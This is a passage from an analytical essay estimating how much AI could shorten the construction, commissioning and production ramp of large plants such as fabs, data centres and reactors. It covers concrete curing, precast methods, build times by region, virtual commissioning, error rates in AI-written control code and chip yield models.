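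The bigger difficulty is that the short queues fill up. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* describes how companies that build their own power plants add to the competition for turbines, and Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* lists piston engines, a common substitute, among the equipment in shortest supply. It would take about 300 turbines of 30 megawatts each to replace the Portsmouth plant's large ones. By Noble's figures, buyers worldwide ordered 846 gas turbines in 2025, about 590 of them smaller than 100 megawatts, so this one project would need about half of a year's orders for turbines in that smaller range.

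Switching to smaller turbines would still save a single plant more time than AI has been shown to save in design or permitting. If the owner of the hypothetical plant replaced its large turbine with small ones that arrived in 18 to 36 months, the project would take 48 to 54 months instead of 78. AI could help redesign the plant around the smaller machines, but most of the time would be saved because the owner was willing to pay for them and their fuel.

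## Building on site

While the owner waits for turbines or transformers, crews can put up the building that will hold them. Exyte's large fab takes 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 30 to 40 million hours of work, along with 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 5,600 miles of cable, Semiconductor Digest reported. At about ten cubic yards a load, the concrete alone takes nearly 80,000 truckloads.

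The hours imply a rough crew size. A full-time worker works about 170 hours a month, or 4,080 over the 24 months Exyte allows for building a fab in the US.

30 million ÷ 4,080 ≈ 7,400 workers

40 million ÷ 4,080 ≈ 9,800 workers

These are averages over two years, so the busiest months need more workers, who are hard to find. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that a data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, needed over 9,000 workers at its peak, and that its developer, Crusoe, raised wages by 30% to attract them.

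To finish the fab in 12 months instead of 24, the owner would need 15,000 to 20,000 people working on the same site. If AI instead cut the labour hours by a tenth and the crew stayed the same size, construction would take 21.6 months, provided that the schedule depends only on labour. Sometimes it doesn't. For example, concrete takes the same time to harden however many people are on site.

### Waiting for concrete

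Concrete hardens because cement reacts with water, a process called hydration. The reaction forms a mineral glue, calcium silicate hydrate, that binds the sand and gravel together. Hydration is fast for a few days and then slows. The Constructor, an engineering website, gives typical strengths of 16% of full strength after one day, 40% after three days, 65% after seven, 90% after 14 and 99% after 28.

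Baten, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) tested 123 concrete mixes in *BOxCrete* and found that early strength varied widely. One mix with little water reached about 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi) after one day and 6,000 psi after three. Another, with more water, reached 710 psi after one day and 3,200 psi after three.

Work on site can continue during the 28 days after a concrete pour. Laboratories usually test samples at 28 days to decide whether the concrete meets its specification, according to FHWA, the US highway agency. The crew's next steps depend on when they can remove the forms (the moulds that hold wet concrete in place) and when the concrete can carry the next load.

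Jha (2023), in *Comparison of Stripping-Times of Formwork for Reinforced Cement Concrete Structures*, compared the rules of six countries. Under American guidance, crews can strip the formwork from walls and columns after 12 hours and from simple floor slabs after 3 to 10 days, depending on the span and the load. An engineer can halve these times if the concrete gains strength early. The Japanese standard sets minimum strengths instead of times, from about 500 psi for the sides of a footing to about 2,000 psi for the underside of a slab. The faster of the two mixes above passed 2,000 psi within a day and the slower one between the first and third days, but both hardened in a laboratory, not on a cold building site.

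Building upwards takes longer. According to Bontigui and colleagues, concrete must reach roughly 75% of its design strength before the next pour can go on top. By The Constructor's figures, that takes about ten days.

Hydration also gives off heat, which the middle of a thick foundation can't lose quickly. The American Concrete Institute's *Technical Questions* gives a maximum temperature of 70°C inside the block and a maximum difference of 19°C between its centre and its surface. If the concrete gets hotter than that, minerals that form later can damage it from within, and if the difference is larger, the block can crack as its surface cools and shrinks faster than its core. The difference commonly peaks on the third or fourth day, according to Construction Specifier's *Assessing mass concrete with thermal control plans*. Engineers can choose a mix that heats up more slowly, but it also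 gains strength more slowly, so ForConstructionPros' *How to Plan and Manage Curing for Mass Concrete Pours* suggests testing it at 42 or 56 days instead of 28. A mix that gains strength quickly could therefore be the wrong choice for the heaviest parts of a fab.

### How much of the wait is custom

The shortest possible wait after a pour is the time the concrete takes, at the temperature on site, to become strong enough for the next job, but crews often wait longer. On 17 paving projects in 13 states, FHWA found that concrete was reaching its required 28-day strength in seven days. The main reason was extra cement, which suppliers often add so that a road can open sooner, although it increases cracking and emissions. Building codes also set different waiting times for the same material. India's code requires crews to leave props under long beams for 21 days, while the British standard that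 Jha reviewed allows removal after 14 days in mild weather.

Crews can avoid needless waiting for concrete to gain strength by using the maturity method, which needs no AI. Sensors in the concrete record its temperature over time, and crews estimate its strength from that record using a curve from earlier tests of the same mix. FHWA says the method shortens schedules and that Iowa has used it for more than two decades, yet many agencies and contractors still don't.

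Chemicals can also shorten the minimum time concrete needs to harden. Calcium chloride is cheap and works well, but it makes reinforcing steel rust. A newer method is to add tiny crystals of calcium silicate hydrate, on which more of the same mineral grows. Golewski and Szostak (2021), in *Application of the C-S-H Phase Nucleating Agents to Improve the Performance*, tested this in concrete for precast parts over the first 72 hours. They cite earlier findings that the crystals help most on the first day, with a smaller benefit lasting until day 28. The crystals are therefore probably more useful to a precast factory that wants to empty its moulds within hours than to a crew that waits a week or more to build the next floor.

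AI can help choose the concrete mix. Meta's system predicts how strong each candidate will be at each age, proposes the most promising ones, and learns from the laboratory results. Meta (2025) reports that after two rounds and minor human adjustments, the system's mixes beat standard low-carbon mixes on strength, speed and emissions. Meta then used one of them in a data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota.

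Meta's *AI for American-Produced Cement and Concrete* (2026) reports that this mix reached full structural strength 43% faster than the original. *Concrete, now with AI. See how at the new Meta data center*, from the supplier Amrize, gives the 43% only for early strength, and IBISWorld's *Low-Carbon Concrete Producers Find Lifeline in Data Center Construction Despite Funding Cuts* applies it to the time taken to reach 4,000 psi. All three figures originate with the companies involved. If the old mix took seven days to reach 4,000 psi, the new one would take four or five, depending on what "43% faster" means.

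Saving two or three days per pour would add up in a tall building, where each floor can be built only after the one below. It matters less for a single slab on the ground. Amrize poured 570 cubic yards of the mix at Rosemount, equal to 0.07% of the volume of concrete in Exyte's fab. Meta says that AI does not change laboratory validation, field trials or engineers' approval.

### Moving the work to a factory

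Precast concrete avoids most of the waiting on site. A factory casts the walls and beams while other crews prepare the ground, so the parts harden before anyone needs them. The factory still has to let each part harden before taking it out of its mould. *Comprehensive Utilization of Industry By-Products in Precast Concrete* gives the required strength as 15 megapascals, or over 80% of the design strength. Factories speed up the hardening with steam and chemicals.

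Clark Pacific, which sells precast concrete structures, claims in *How Precast Concrete Reduces Data Center Construction Costs While Accelerating Schedules* that its structures go up 30 to 50% faster than competitors', saving two to four months. Precast alone doesn't guarantee a quick project, since a two-storey precast data centre in Virginia still took 18 to 20 months, according to Bontigui and colleagues.

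Simpler buildings seem to save more time. At Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the data centre company QTS used a prefabricated steel frame and delivered the building in about 11 months. In Abilene, crews enclosed each hall with 672 factory-made panels, installing 15 to 20 a day, and made it weatherproof in under eight weeks. Meta has built even simpler, fabric-covered halls in Ohio. Eight were standing nine months after the company announced them, though such halls still need power, cooling and commissioning before they can run computers.

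Factories can also assemble the electrical rooms and cooling equipment. In the model that Bontigui and colleagues built to check vendors' claims, modular construction shortens the building period by about 36%, or seven to nine months. Assembling only the power equipment off site shortens it from 16.7 months to about 13. These modelled savings depend on factories having capacity for the orders. Crews would still have to pour the foundations on site.

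### Why Taiwan builds fabs faster

Crews can build much faster without new technology, as they do in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware published Exyte's comparison of build times by region, measured from the start of permitting and design.

| Region | Month in which construction starts | Months of construction | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
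| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| US | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* also gives 19 months as the Taiwanese average, while Semiconductor Digest mentions one very large fab there that took about 20.

Projects take 19 months longer in the US than in Taiwan, because construction starts eight months later and takes 11 months longer. Even if US permits and design took no time, construction alone would take five months longer than an entire project in Taiwan. Construction in Europe is no faster than in the US but starts four months earlier.

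Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz credits Taiwan's supply chain and experience. He says Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the builders already know the work from doing it every day. Exyte also points to complex regulation and a less experienced workforce in the US. Tom's Hardware adds that crews in Taiwan work around the clock, unlike those in the US or Europe. Exyte has not divided the 11 months among these causes, so it's hard to know how many of those months AI could recover.

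AI might supply some of the experience, for instance by answering a pipefitter's question from the records of earlier fabs. It can't staff a night shift without robots, or put a supplier an hour's drive from the site. Taiwan builds 1.85 times faster than the US, but even that speed would not finish the hypothetical plant from the earlier sections any sooner while it waits for its equipment.

### Colossus and the usual pace of data centres

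The best-known case of fast construction is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which the company had running in 122 days. Musk had received quotes of 18 to 24 months. He explained the difference by saying that xAI had no time to put up a building, so it looked for an empty factory in good condition, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*.

xAI found a Memphis factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, the plant had 785,000 square feet of space, floors strong enough for racks of servers, and an industrial electricity supply. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus* puts that supply at 15 megawatts. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives 300 megawatts for the finished site, about 20 times as much, so xAI used gas turbines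 on trailers to provide more power.

The 122 days therefore cover only the time xAI took to fit out an existing building with its first system. Doubling that system to around 200,000 chips took another 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*.

A fairer comparison is the 150 days that Epoch AI allows for the interior, racks and network after the roof is finished. Colossus beat that by less than a fifth. This somewhat understates xAI's speed, because xAI also had to bring in most of the power and cooling, but the gain is still far smaller than the 4.5- to 6-fold speedup implied by the quotes of 18 to 24 months.

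Companies' own dates also need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied Colossus and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and found that announcements didn't always match the activity visible in satellite images.

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that the largest sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. The top of that range looks inconsistent with Epoch AI's figure of under two years. The longer times may run until a site reaches one gigawatt, which Epoch AI tracks separately. Epoch AI's dates are also approximate, because sharp satellite images are sporadic and companies define "operational" differently.

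Data centre construction seems to be getting faster. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a study of 138 US projects by SynMax, which sells satellite data, finds that build times have fallen by five months, not counting projects that never broke ground. Bisnow reports that xAI's second Memphis site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while other companies took around 15 months at comparable sites. Simpler buildings, factory-made parts and a willingness to pay for speed could explain such gains without AI.

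### What AI does on site

Generative scheduling software tries thousands of sequences for the jobs on a site and shows the planner which ones finish soonest or cost least. When a delivery is late, the planner can rerun the software the same day. ThinkSet Magazine's *Hyperscale Data Center Construction* (2026) expects such tools to make better use of a site's labour and space, but says they may not remove physical, regulatory and labour limits. It also warns of new disputes, presumably because contractors who miss a date may blame a schedule that nobody can explain.

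Software can check whether the crew is on schedule by comparing pictures of the site with the 3D model. Someone walks through the building with a camera, and the software marks which pipes, walls and cable trays are in place. A manager can then see that a floor is behind without waiting for the monthly meeting, which leaves more time to react, although the crew still has to install whatever is missing.

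Suffolk, a large US builder, launched a programme in June 2026 that combines several of these tools. The programme places AI engineers with site teams, and they sit in on schedule updates and drawing reviews. Suffolk says spoken updates have cut the time needed to revise a schedule from several days to hours, and that its software finds conflicts between drawings before construction starts. It is also testing AI on monthly payment applications for a multibillion-dollar project in the Midwest, and expects this to save the team more than 40 hours a month.

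These are company figures, and the 40 hours are office work. On Exyte's fab, crews work well over a million hours a month, so 40 hours would be about 0.003% of the total. Faster payment might help the schedule by more than that, because unpaid subcontractors can slow down or leave.

Suffolk does not compare its projects with similar ones built without the tools. Such comparisons are difficult because sites differ in ground, weather and crews. But data centre campuses now contain many nearly identical halls. A builder could use AI scheduling on half of them, chosen at random, and compare the finish dates, which would be more convincing evidence than any of the figures vendors now quote.

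### Construction robots in 2026

Robots have made the most progress in moving earth. In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics, a company led by former Waymo engineers, had excavators working in Texas and Nevada with nobody in the cab. According to Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, a site manager sets the plan, and the machine clears ground, digs, fills and makes rough cuts for foundations. It stops for people and trucks, and calls for help if it gets stuck. More delicate digging is still in development.

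On a 130-acre factory site in the US Southwest, Bedrock's machines moved more than 65,000 of the roughly 700,000 cubic yards of earth and rock that the contractor, Sundt, planned to move. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reported that Sundt put the machines at about 10% of its excavator use. These figures don't show that the robots dig about as fast as people, because 700,000 cubic yards is the total for the whole job, not the amount moved so far. Neither account gives cubic yards per hour.

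The robots also loaded trucks that people drove, as a human operator would. If there are too few trucks, a faster excavator waits for the next one. Bedrock's chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, told Oitzman that speeding up a project takes excavators, bulldozers, trucks and graders that work together, which the company still has to develop. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* (2026) adds that a handful of deployments is too few to show yet whether the machines will relieve the operator shortage.

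Robots could help most by working longer hours. Earthwork on the Southwest site already ran 12 hours a day, seven days a week, so machines that never stopped could at most double the daily digging hours. If earthwork took two months and the trucks kept up, that would save one month. Crews could then start pouring foundations a month earlier, because they can't pour until the ground is ready.

Other robots do similarly repetitive work outdoors. ENR mentions machines that dig trenches and drive piles for Bechtel, and small loaders that carried solar panels to the people installing them. Robots have a harder time inside a half-finished building, because walls go up, materials move and people walk about. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* (2026) announced a partnership with the software company FieldAI to get robots working in such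 places. However, being able to walk through a building site doesn't necessarily mean a robot can do work such as wiring.

Electricians work 30 to 40% of the hours on a data centre project, according to Bontigui and colleagues. If robots did everything else, each project would still need those hours from people, and the same number of electricians could complete no more data centres a year than they do now.

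## Commissioning and start-up

Commissioning means testing each system after electricians and pipefitters finish it, and fixing whatever doesn't work. In the hypothetical plant from the earlier sections, saving a week in commissioning means the project finishes a week earlier.

Commissioning follows similar steps in most plants. For a circuit that pumps cooling water to a machine, for example, engineers first walk along it with the drawings and check that each part is the right one and faces the right way. Crews fill the pipes with water at well above working pressure to find leaks, then flush out sand, rust and bits of weld that could wreck the pump. Electricians test the insulation, switch on the power and run the motor briefly to check which way it turns.

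Engineers next test the control loops, each of which consists of a sensor, a controller and a device such as a valve. An engineer feeds in a false temperature, checks that the control room shows the same number, and watches whether the right valve moves in the right direction. A large plant can have thousands of loops. Engineers run the whole circuit only after these checks, and later run several systems together, causing some failures on purpose. In the final performance test, the plant must sustain the output specified in its contract for a set number of hours or days. The builder then hands the plant and its test records to the operators.

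### Testing a data centre

Data centre builders sort these steps into five levels, defined in *Commissioning and Performance Validation* by ASHRAE, the US society of heating and cooling engineers. *Master Data Center Commissioning* (Mojzesz, 2026) gives an example from a 12-megawatt expansion in Texas, listing the project week of each backup power test. Mojzesz writes for a company that sells construction software, so the example illustrates the sequence but isn't evidence of typical times.

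| Level | What engineers test | Week in Mojzesz's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment, at the maker's factory | 10 |
| 2 | Delivery and installation on site | 18 |
| 3 | Single components | 27 |
| 4 | Each system at work | 31 |
| 5 | All systems together, including failures | 34 |

The 24 weeks between the first test and the last include shipping and installation. Mojzesz allows 10 to 14 weeks for all five levels on a project of more than $60 million, compared with four to six weeks for an ordinary building.

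A data centre takes longer to commission partly because it must survive a power cut. At level 5, engineers deliberately cut the grid supply. Batteries must carry the load until the generators start, and the cooling must recover before anything overheats. Portable equipment called load banks draws as much power as the computers would. The electrical equipment maker ABB warns that the test drains the batteries, so the test plan has to allow time to recharge them.

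Some of the waiting is easier to remove. ASHRAE explains that finished systems traditionally stood idle between commissioning levels while engineers waited for a large part of the building to be ready. Builders on tight schedules now hand over smaller blocks, so engineers can test one while crews install the next. This doesn't require AI, but smaller blocks are harder to schedule and track, and scheduling software could help with that.

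### Testing a reactor

Akkuyu 1, Turkey's first nuclear power reactor, went through most of its commissioning in 2026. Rosatom, the Russian state company building it, announced the end of construction in June, after about eight years. Crews had loaded dummy fuel by then, and cold tests began on about 21 June, according to World Nuclear News' *Cold hydraulic tests under way at Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026).

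Cold tests check the reactor's main water circuit for leaks and clean the main pipes, according to *Tianwan 8 completes key commissioning tests* (World Nuclear News, 2026), a report on a Chinese reactor. At Akkuyu 1 in Turkey, crews raised the pressure to 24.5 megapascals, about one and a half times the normal level, and had finished the tests by 9 October (World Nuclear News, *Hydraulic tests completed at Turkey's Akkuyu 1*, 2026).

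Hot tests at Akkuyu 1 were under way by 19 November. Crews gradually heat the water to 285°C at 16.5 megapascals, using outside power because the reactor still holds only dummy fuel. They check pipes for vibration, try out the safety systems and simulate departures from normal operation. Then the Turkish regulator inspects the reactor and decides whether to permit fuel loading, which Rosatom hoped to begin in December, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026). If loading begins in December, the tests before it will have taken between five and six and a half months.

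Loading the fuel is quick. Global Times' *China’s Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant Unit 7 completes nuclear fuel loading* (2026) reported that crews at Tianwan 7, a Chinese reactor of the same type, loaded 163 fuel assemblies between 12 and 18 August. Operators then start the chain reaction at very low power and compare the reactor's behaviour with predictions. They connect the reactor to the grid and raise the power in steps, running more tests at each one. Chinese operators finish by running the reactor continuously at full power for 168 hours.

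Heating accounts for very little of the five months or more at Akkuyu. Operators limit how fast they heat a reactor because thick steel comes under stress when one side is much hotter than the other. But at an assumed 20°C an hour, going from 25°C to 285°C takes only 13 hours. Most of the time must go into preparing and running the tests, inspecting the results, making repairs and waiting. Rosatom hasn't published a breakdown, so it's hard to say how much time AI could save, but the physical minimum is probably well below five months.

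### Running the control software on a simulated plant

Engineers can test a plant's control software more thoroughly than any other part before the plant exists. The software usually runs on programmable logic controllers, which are rugged industrial computers. Each controller repeats a cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs.

In virtual commissioning, engineers build a model of the plant with its moving parts, sensors and motors, and connect it to a real controller or a software copy of one. When the control code opens a valve, the model calculates the new flow and sends back the reading a real sensor would give. Engineers can make a simulated valve stick or a sensor fail and see how the code responds. Operators can rehearse starting the plant and shutting it down in an emergency. The engineers rerun the tests after each correction to the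 code.

Fault injection matters because programmers tend to write code for the situations they expect. *Virtual Commissioning of Industrial Control Systems* (Schamp, Van De Ginste and colleagues at Ghent University, 2019) cites earlier work in which the most frequent fault was code that did not react to an undefined state of the machine. The paper proposes software that records a video whenever the simulated machine makes a change of state that the engineers have not allowed.

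Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte wants to do this for a whole fab. According to Semiconductor Digest, he calls virtual commissioning the best way for Western builders to catch up with their more experienced rivals in Taiwan. They would start during planning and design and commission the fab on its digital twin, a detailed computer model, before building it. This would reveal obstacles early, so an inexperienced team could in effect make its mistakes in the model. It could also cut running costs and emissions.

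The argument makes sense for control software and for the order of work, but a fab changes while crews build it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, Blaschitz's colleague Ricky To says that matching the design model to the building can be extremely slow. Robots can scan the building, but the scanning is slow too, and the models are so large that staff must split them to load them onto a tablet. Exyte is trying to automate the comparison. Until that works, a successful virtual test shows only that the fab would run if crews built it exactly as modeled.

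### How much time virtual commissioning saves

The best-known figures come from small experiments. Schamp and colleagues report that commissioning time on the real machine fell by 73% in an earlier small-scale test at Ghent. *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006) describes an experiment from the Technical University of Munich in which two groups of programmers wrote control software for the same plant, but only one group used virtual commissioning. That experiment is probably the source of the 75% saving that vendors such as Xcelgo still quote.

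Both experiments took place in the laboratory. The Munich researchers explain that nobody can measure the time saved on a real project, because commissioning is unpredictable. Schamp and colleagues note that a project is commissioned only once, so there is no second run to compare it with. The 73% also excludes the hours spent on the model beforehand.

Xcelgo's *What is virtual commissioning?* also says that nearly two-thirds of commissioning time goes into testing and fixing control software. If so, perfect software would save at most two-thirds of the time, less than the 75% saving given on the same page. The saving could be larger only if the model also prevented other kinds of fault.

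Vendors report a wide range of time savings from their own projects. Unity's *How SpiraTec is redefining manufacturing with open commissioning and collaborative innovation* reports a 30% cut in commissioning time at a warehouse with 12 simulated controllers. Siemens' *Virtual commissioning* describes an Austrian company that cut a customer's downtime from nine weeks to three when improving an existing system, rather than starting up a new one. For a whole plant, 30% seems a safer guide than 73%, because much of the work there doesn't involve software.

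Kunz, Weber and colleagues surveyed 30 practitioners in Germany for *Virtual Commissioning and the Use of Extended Reality and Automated Testing* (2023). About 55% used virtual commissioning, though nearly half of those did so rarely. The benefits they had seen included fewer faults (76%) and less commissioning time (71%). The main obstacle to using it was the effort of building the models, which 89% mentioned.

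If AI could build a usable model from the design files in a day, companies could simulate plants that they now test only on site. The model would still need checking, particularly if the same AI had written the control code.

### AI that writes control code

Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026. According to Siemens (2026), the agent plans, writes and validates control software, revising its work until it meets set quality standards. An engineer can describe a machine in plain language and get a structured software project in minutes instead of the days it used to take. The agent also reads electrical design files, flags mismatched names and writes test routines, and engineers review the results.

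Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* says that more than 100 companies use the agent and that work gets done two to five times faster than by hand. The company doesn't describe the tasks or how they were timed. Most of this work happens during construction, before commissioning begins, so writing code faster won't bring the start-up forward unless the code was going to be late. The agent could save more time on site, where engineers wait for a programmer to correct a fault before they can repeat a test.

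Two studies from October 2026 measured how often AI-written control code is wrong, though neither tested Siemens' agent. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models 100 tasks of moving machines and handling goods. It ran each program against a simulated plant under several conditions, for a total of 473 cases. One program signalled a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper took slightly longer than usual, the lift went up without the part.

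| Difficulty | What the program had to coordinate | Success of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One function | 84% |
| Medium | Several functions of one job | 84% |
| Hard | Separate jobs that share equipment | 25% |

In the hard tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of motion-control runs and 32% of goods-handling runs. These tasks most resemble a real plant, where many jobs share equipment. However, the models had one attempt at each program and could not run it first, conditions few human programmers would accept. The team also has not compared its simulated machines with real ones.

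Kim and colleagues also tried four methods that add checks to code generation, and found no consistent improvement. In one case, the AI misread a sensor signal when writing both the code and the checks. The code made the machine hold a part until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could confirm only after the machine let go. The program passed its checks, but a real machine would have stood still. An AI-built plant model would need an independent check for the same reason.

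*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 301 shorter tasks, half of which need no more than 29 lines of code, and compared each program's outputs with those of a correct program after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of generating the code, 84% of the programs compiled into something a controller can run, but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote five versions and picked one using their own tests, the average share that behaved correctly rose from 75% to 83%.

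Many of the errors were brief. Of 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly, 98 ended with the right outputs, so checking only the final state would have missed them. On site, a valve that opens a moment too early might cause a fault that takes engineers days to trace.

GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the error rates are probably lower. Even a low rate matters in a plant with thousands of control loops. Programmers who used AI without testing the code on a simulated plant could lose some of the weeks they saved in the office to making corrections on site, where every correction delays the start-up.

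### Sorting a hundred days of tests

Suppose commissioning the invented plant takes 100 days, divided as in the table below. The division is made up. Assume that the 73% saving from the Ghent experiment applies to the software, and that AI halves the time needed to find the cause of a fault by comparing sensor records with the drawings and suggesting where to look.

| Work | Days now | Days with simulation and AI |
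|---|---|---|
| Correcting control software and test procedures | 30 | 8 |
| Finding the causes of other faults | 20 | 10 |
| Repairs, and waiting for parts and inspectors | 15 | 15 |
| Flushing, pressure tests, heating and running | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 68 |

Commissioning becomes about 1.5 times faster, so the plant is ready after about 47 months instead of 48. If simulation and AI eliminated all the time in the first two rows, 50 days would remain, so commissioning could become at most twice as fast.

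The 35 days of physical running could be reduced somewhat, because some of them are spent repeating failed tests. If repeats took ten of those days, and better software and preparation prevented half the failures, commissioning would take 63 days instead of 68. The engineers would have to do the simulation while crews were still building, so the project would need staff and a finished control design at a busy time.

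### Faults in the real plant

A simulation can contain only the faults that someone thought of or that follow from the design. In Mojzesz's Texas example, a swapped pair of wires made the monitoring system show an open circuit breaker as closed. The drawings were correct, so no model built from them would have revealed the mistake. The repair took 45 minutes, but someone had to operate the breaker and look at it to find the problem. AI could suggest swapped wires as the cause as soon as the readings disagreed.

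ASHRAE recommends bringing sensors and control systems into service early, since their records help with troubleshooting in levels 4 and 5 of commissioning. AI would need the same records, but builders often finish these systems last, so the least data is available when most faults appear.

Commissioning is also dangerous, which limits how fast crews should work even when they know what to do next. In February 2010, six workers died at the Kleen Energy power plant in Connecticut. Crews were cleaning fuel pipes by blowing natural gas through them, and the gas exploded. When engineers try new control code on a real machine, they usually start at low speed or low pressure, with someone standing by to stop it. They would have good reason to take the same precautions with AI-written code, at least until its safety record in simulated plants improves.

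When starting up a reactor, the operator also has to stop at certain points until the regulator agrees to let it continue. AI could prepare the test records for Akkuyu's inspectors overnight, but the inspectors would still decide how long to spend reviewing them.

### When builders skip tests

Builders can safely leave out some paperwork. ASHRAE suggests letting engineers continue using preliminary results written up on site, instead of waiting for a formal report from the office. But someone must review those results before the next test, rather than just being told that the last one is over.

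ASHRAE says builders should never cut short the cleaning of liquid cooling systems to save time. Dirt can clog the cold plates, through which coolant flows to carry heat away from the chips. Clearing them after the computers are in place can delay a project far longer than flushing the pipes would have. In Mojzesz's illustrative example of another fault found late, a timing error in the controls appears only at level 5. Correcting it costs $9,700, repeating the test costs $96,400, and the opening slips by five days.

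A better reason to skip tests is that a design has already worked several times, so engineers learn little by proving it again. Some tests of the AP1000, a US reactor design, apply only to the first plant or the first three. But a wire can be swapped in the fortieth data hall even if the first 39 were wired correctly, so tests of workmanship have to continue. Mission Critical Magazine advises builders of the largest data centres to verify everything rather than a sample. AI could make complete checks cheaper by reading every test record, though people or robots would still have to carry out the tests.

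Berlin's new airport shows the risk of squeezing a test programme. It was due to open on 3 June 2012, but the owners postponed the opening less than four weeks before because the fire protection system was not ready. They had proposed that staff open doors by hand until the automatic system worked. The airport did not open until October 2020. More testing would not have prevented the faults, which were in the design and construction, but earlier tests would have revealed them before the owners set an opening date.

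How much testing an owner can skip before start-up depends on what happens if the plant fails. A company that trains AI can restart an interrupted training run from its last saved state, so it might open a data hall before finishing the power-cut tests and gain a few weeks. A reactor owner can't do the same, because a cooling failure could damage the fuel and release radiation.

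## The ramp to full output

A plant can pass its performance test and still be months or years from its planned output. Engineers watch the plant closely during the test, but in everyday production, machines break down, operators are still learning, and some of the product is faulty. A fab's output of good chips is the number of wafers it finishes times the chips per wafer times the yield, so a fab that finishes half the planned wafers at half the planned yield makes a quarter of the planned chips.

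Owners tend to underestimate how long the ramp will take. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected confidential data on 44 North American oil, chemical and mineral plants for the research institute RAND. The owners had planned for start-up to take about three and a half months on average, but it took seven, and 34 in the slowest case. They point out that a first year without any output costs an owner about as much as an extra year of construction.

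### How defects reduce the yield

A speck of dust or a gap in a thin film can stop a chip from working. Let A be the area of a chip in square centimetres and D the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If the defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

Y = exp(−A × D)

To see why, divide the chip into n tiny squares. Each has an AD/n chance of containing a defect, so the chance that all are clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches exp(−AD).

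Suppose a new process has 0.5 defects per square centimetre and a mature one has 0.1.

| Chip | Yield at D = 0.5 | Yield at D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm², roughly a phone processor | 61% | 90% |
| 8 cm², roughly a large AI chip | 2% | 45% |

The same improvement raises the output of small chips by half and the output of large ones almost 25-fold. This is one reason companies often start a new process with small chips.

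The formula is too pessimistic for large chips, because real defects tend to cluster. A scratch may put five defects on one chip and leave its neighbours alone. UMBC's *Economics*, a set of lecture notes on chip testing, illustrates this with a wafer of 22 chips, of which 12 work if the defects are scattered and 17 if they are clustered. Among the corrections that MIT OpenCourseWare compares is the negative binomial model:

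Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

A low α means that defects cluster strongly, and a very high α gives nearly the same result as the simple formula. With α = 2, the large chip's yield is 11% for the new process and 51% for the mature one. Chipmakers can also sell some faulty chips as cheaper models by switching off the broken part.

### The learning loop

Engineers lower the defect density by trial and error. They run wafers through the fab, test the chips, look for the cause of the failures, change the process, and run more wafers to see whether the change worked. If chips near the edge of the wafer keep failing, for example, they may compare the records of good and bad wafers and find that most of the bad ones went through the same etching machine. They then adjust that machine's gas flow and run more wafers.

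Each new attempt is slow because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and waits in a queue before many of them. The whole process takes "a number of months" (Krueger, 2011).

Suppose that processing takes ten weeks and analysis takes two. Each loop then lasts 12 weeks, and a team that waits for each result before making its next change completes 4.3 loops a year. If AI cuts the analysis to one hour, the team completes 5.2. By Amdahl's law again, making the analysis 336 times faster speeds up learning by a factor of only 1.2, because processing still takes ten weeks.

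AI could save more time by choosing better changes than by speeding up analysis. If each loop removes 30% of the remaining defects, getting from 0.5 defects per square centimetre to 0.1 takes five loops, or 60 weeks with slow analysis and 50 with fast. If better choices removed half of the remaining defects each time, three loops would be enough, taking 30 weeks with fast analysis. Faster analysis alone would therefore save 10 weeks, and better choices would save another 20.

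### Getting results without waiting ten weeks

Engineers had several ways to learn faster long before AI. In a short loop, they run a wafer through only the steps they suspect and then test simple structures, such as long wires, for breaks and short circuits. This can take days or a couple of weeks. They also inspect wafers between steps, so they often find a defect long before the chip is finished.

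Engineers can also run experiments in parallel. Wafers usually travel in batches of 25. Three settings at two levels each make eight combinations, so an engineer can test each combination on three wafers from a single batch and get all eight results in the time one batch takes. This works as long as the choice of one experiment doesn't depend on the result of another.

A fab can also process trial wafers ahead of others. Wafers spend much of their time in the fab waiting for a free machine, so the ten weeks in the example are well above the physical minimum. But moving a wafer ahead delays others, and a new fab has customers waiting.

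The table shows what these methods do to the invented ramp, assuming two weeks of processing for a short loop.

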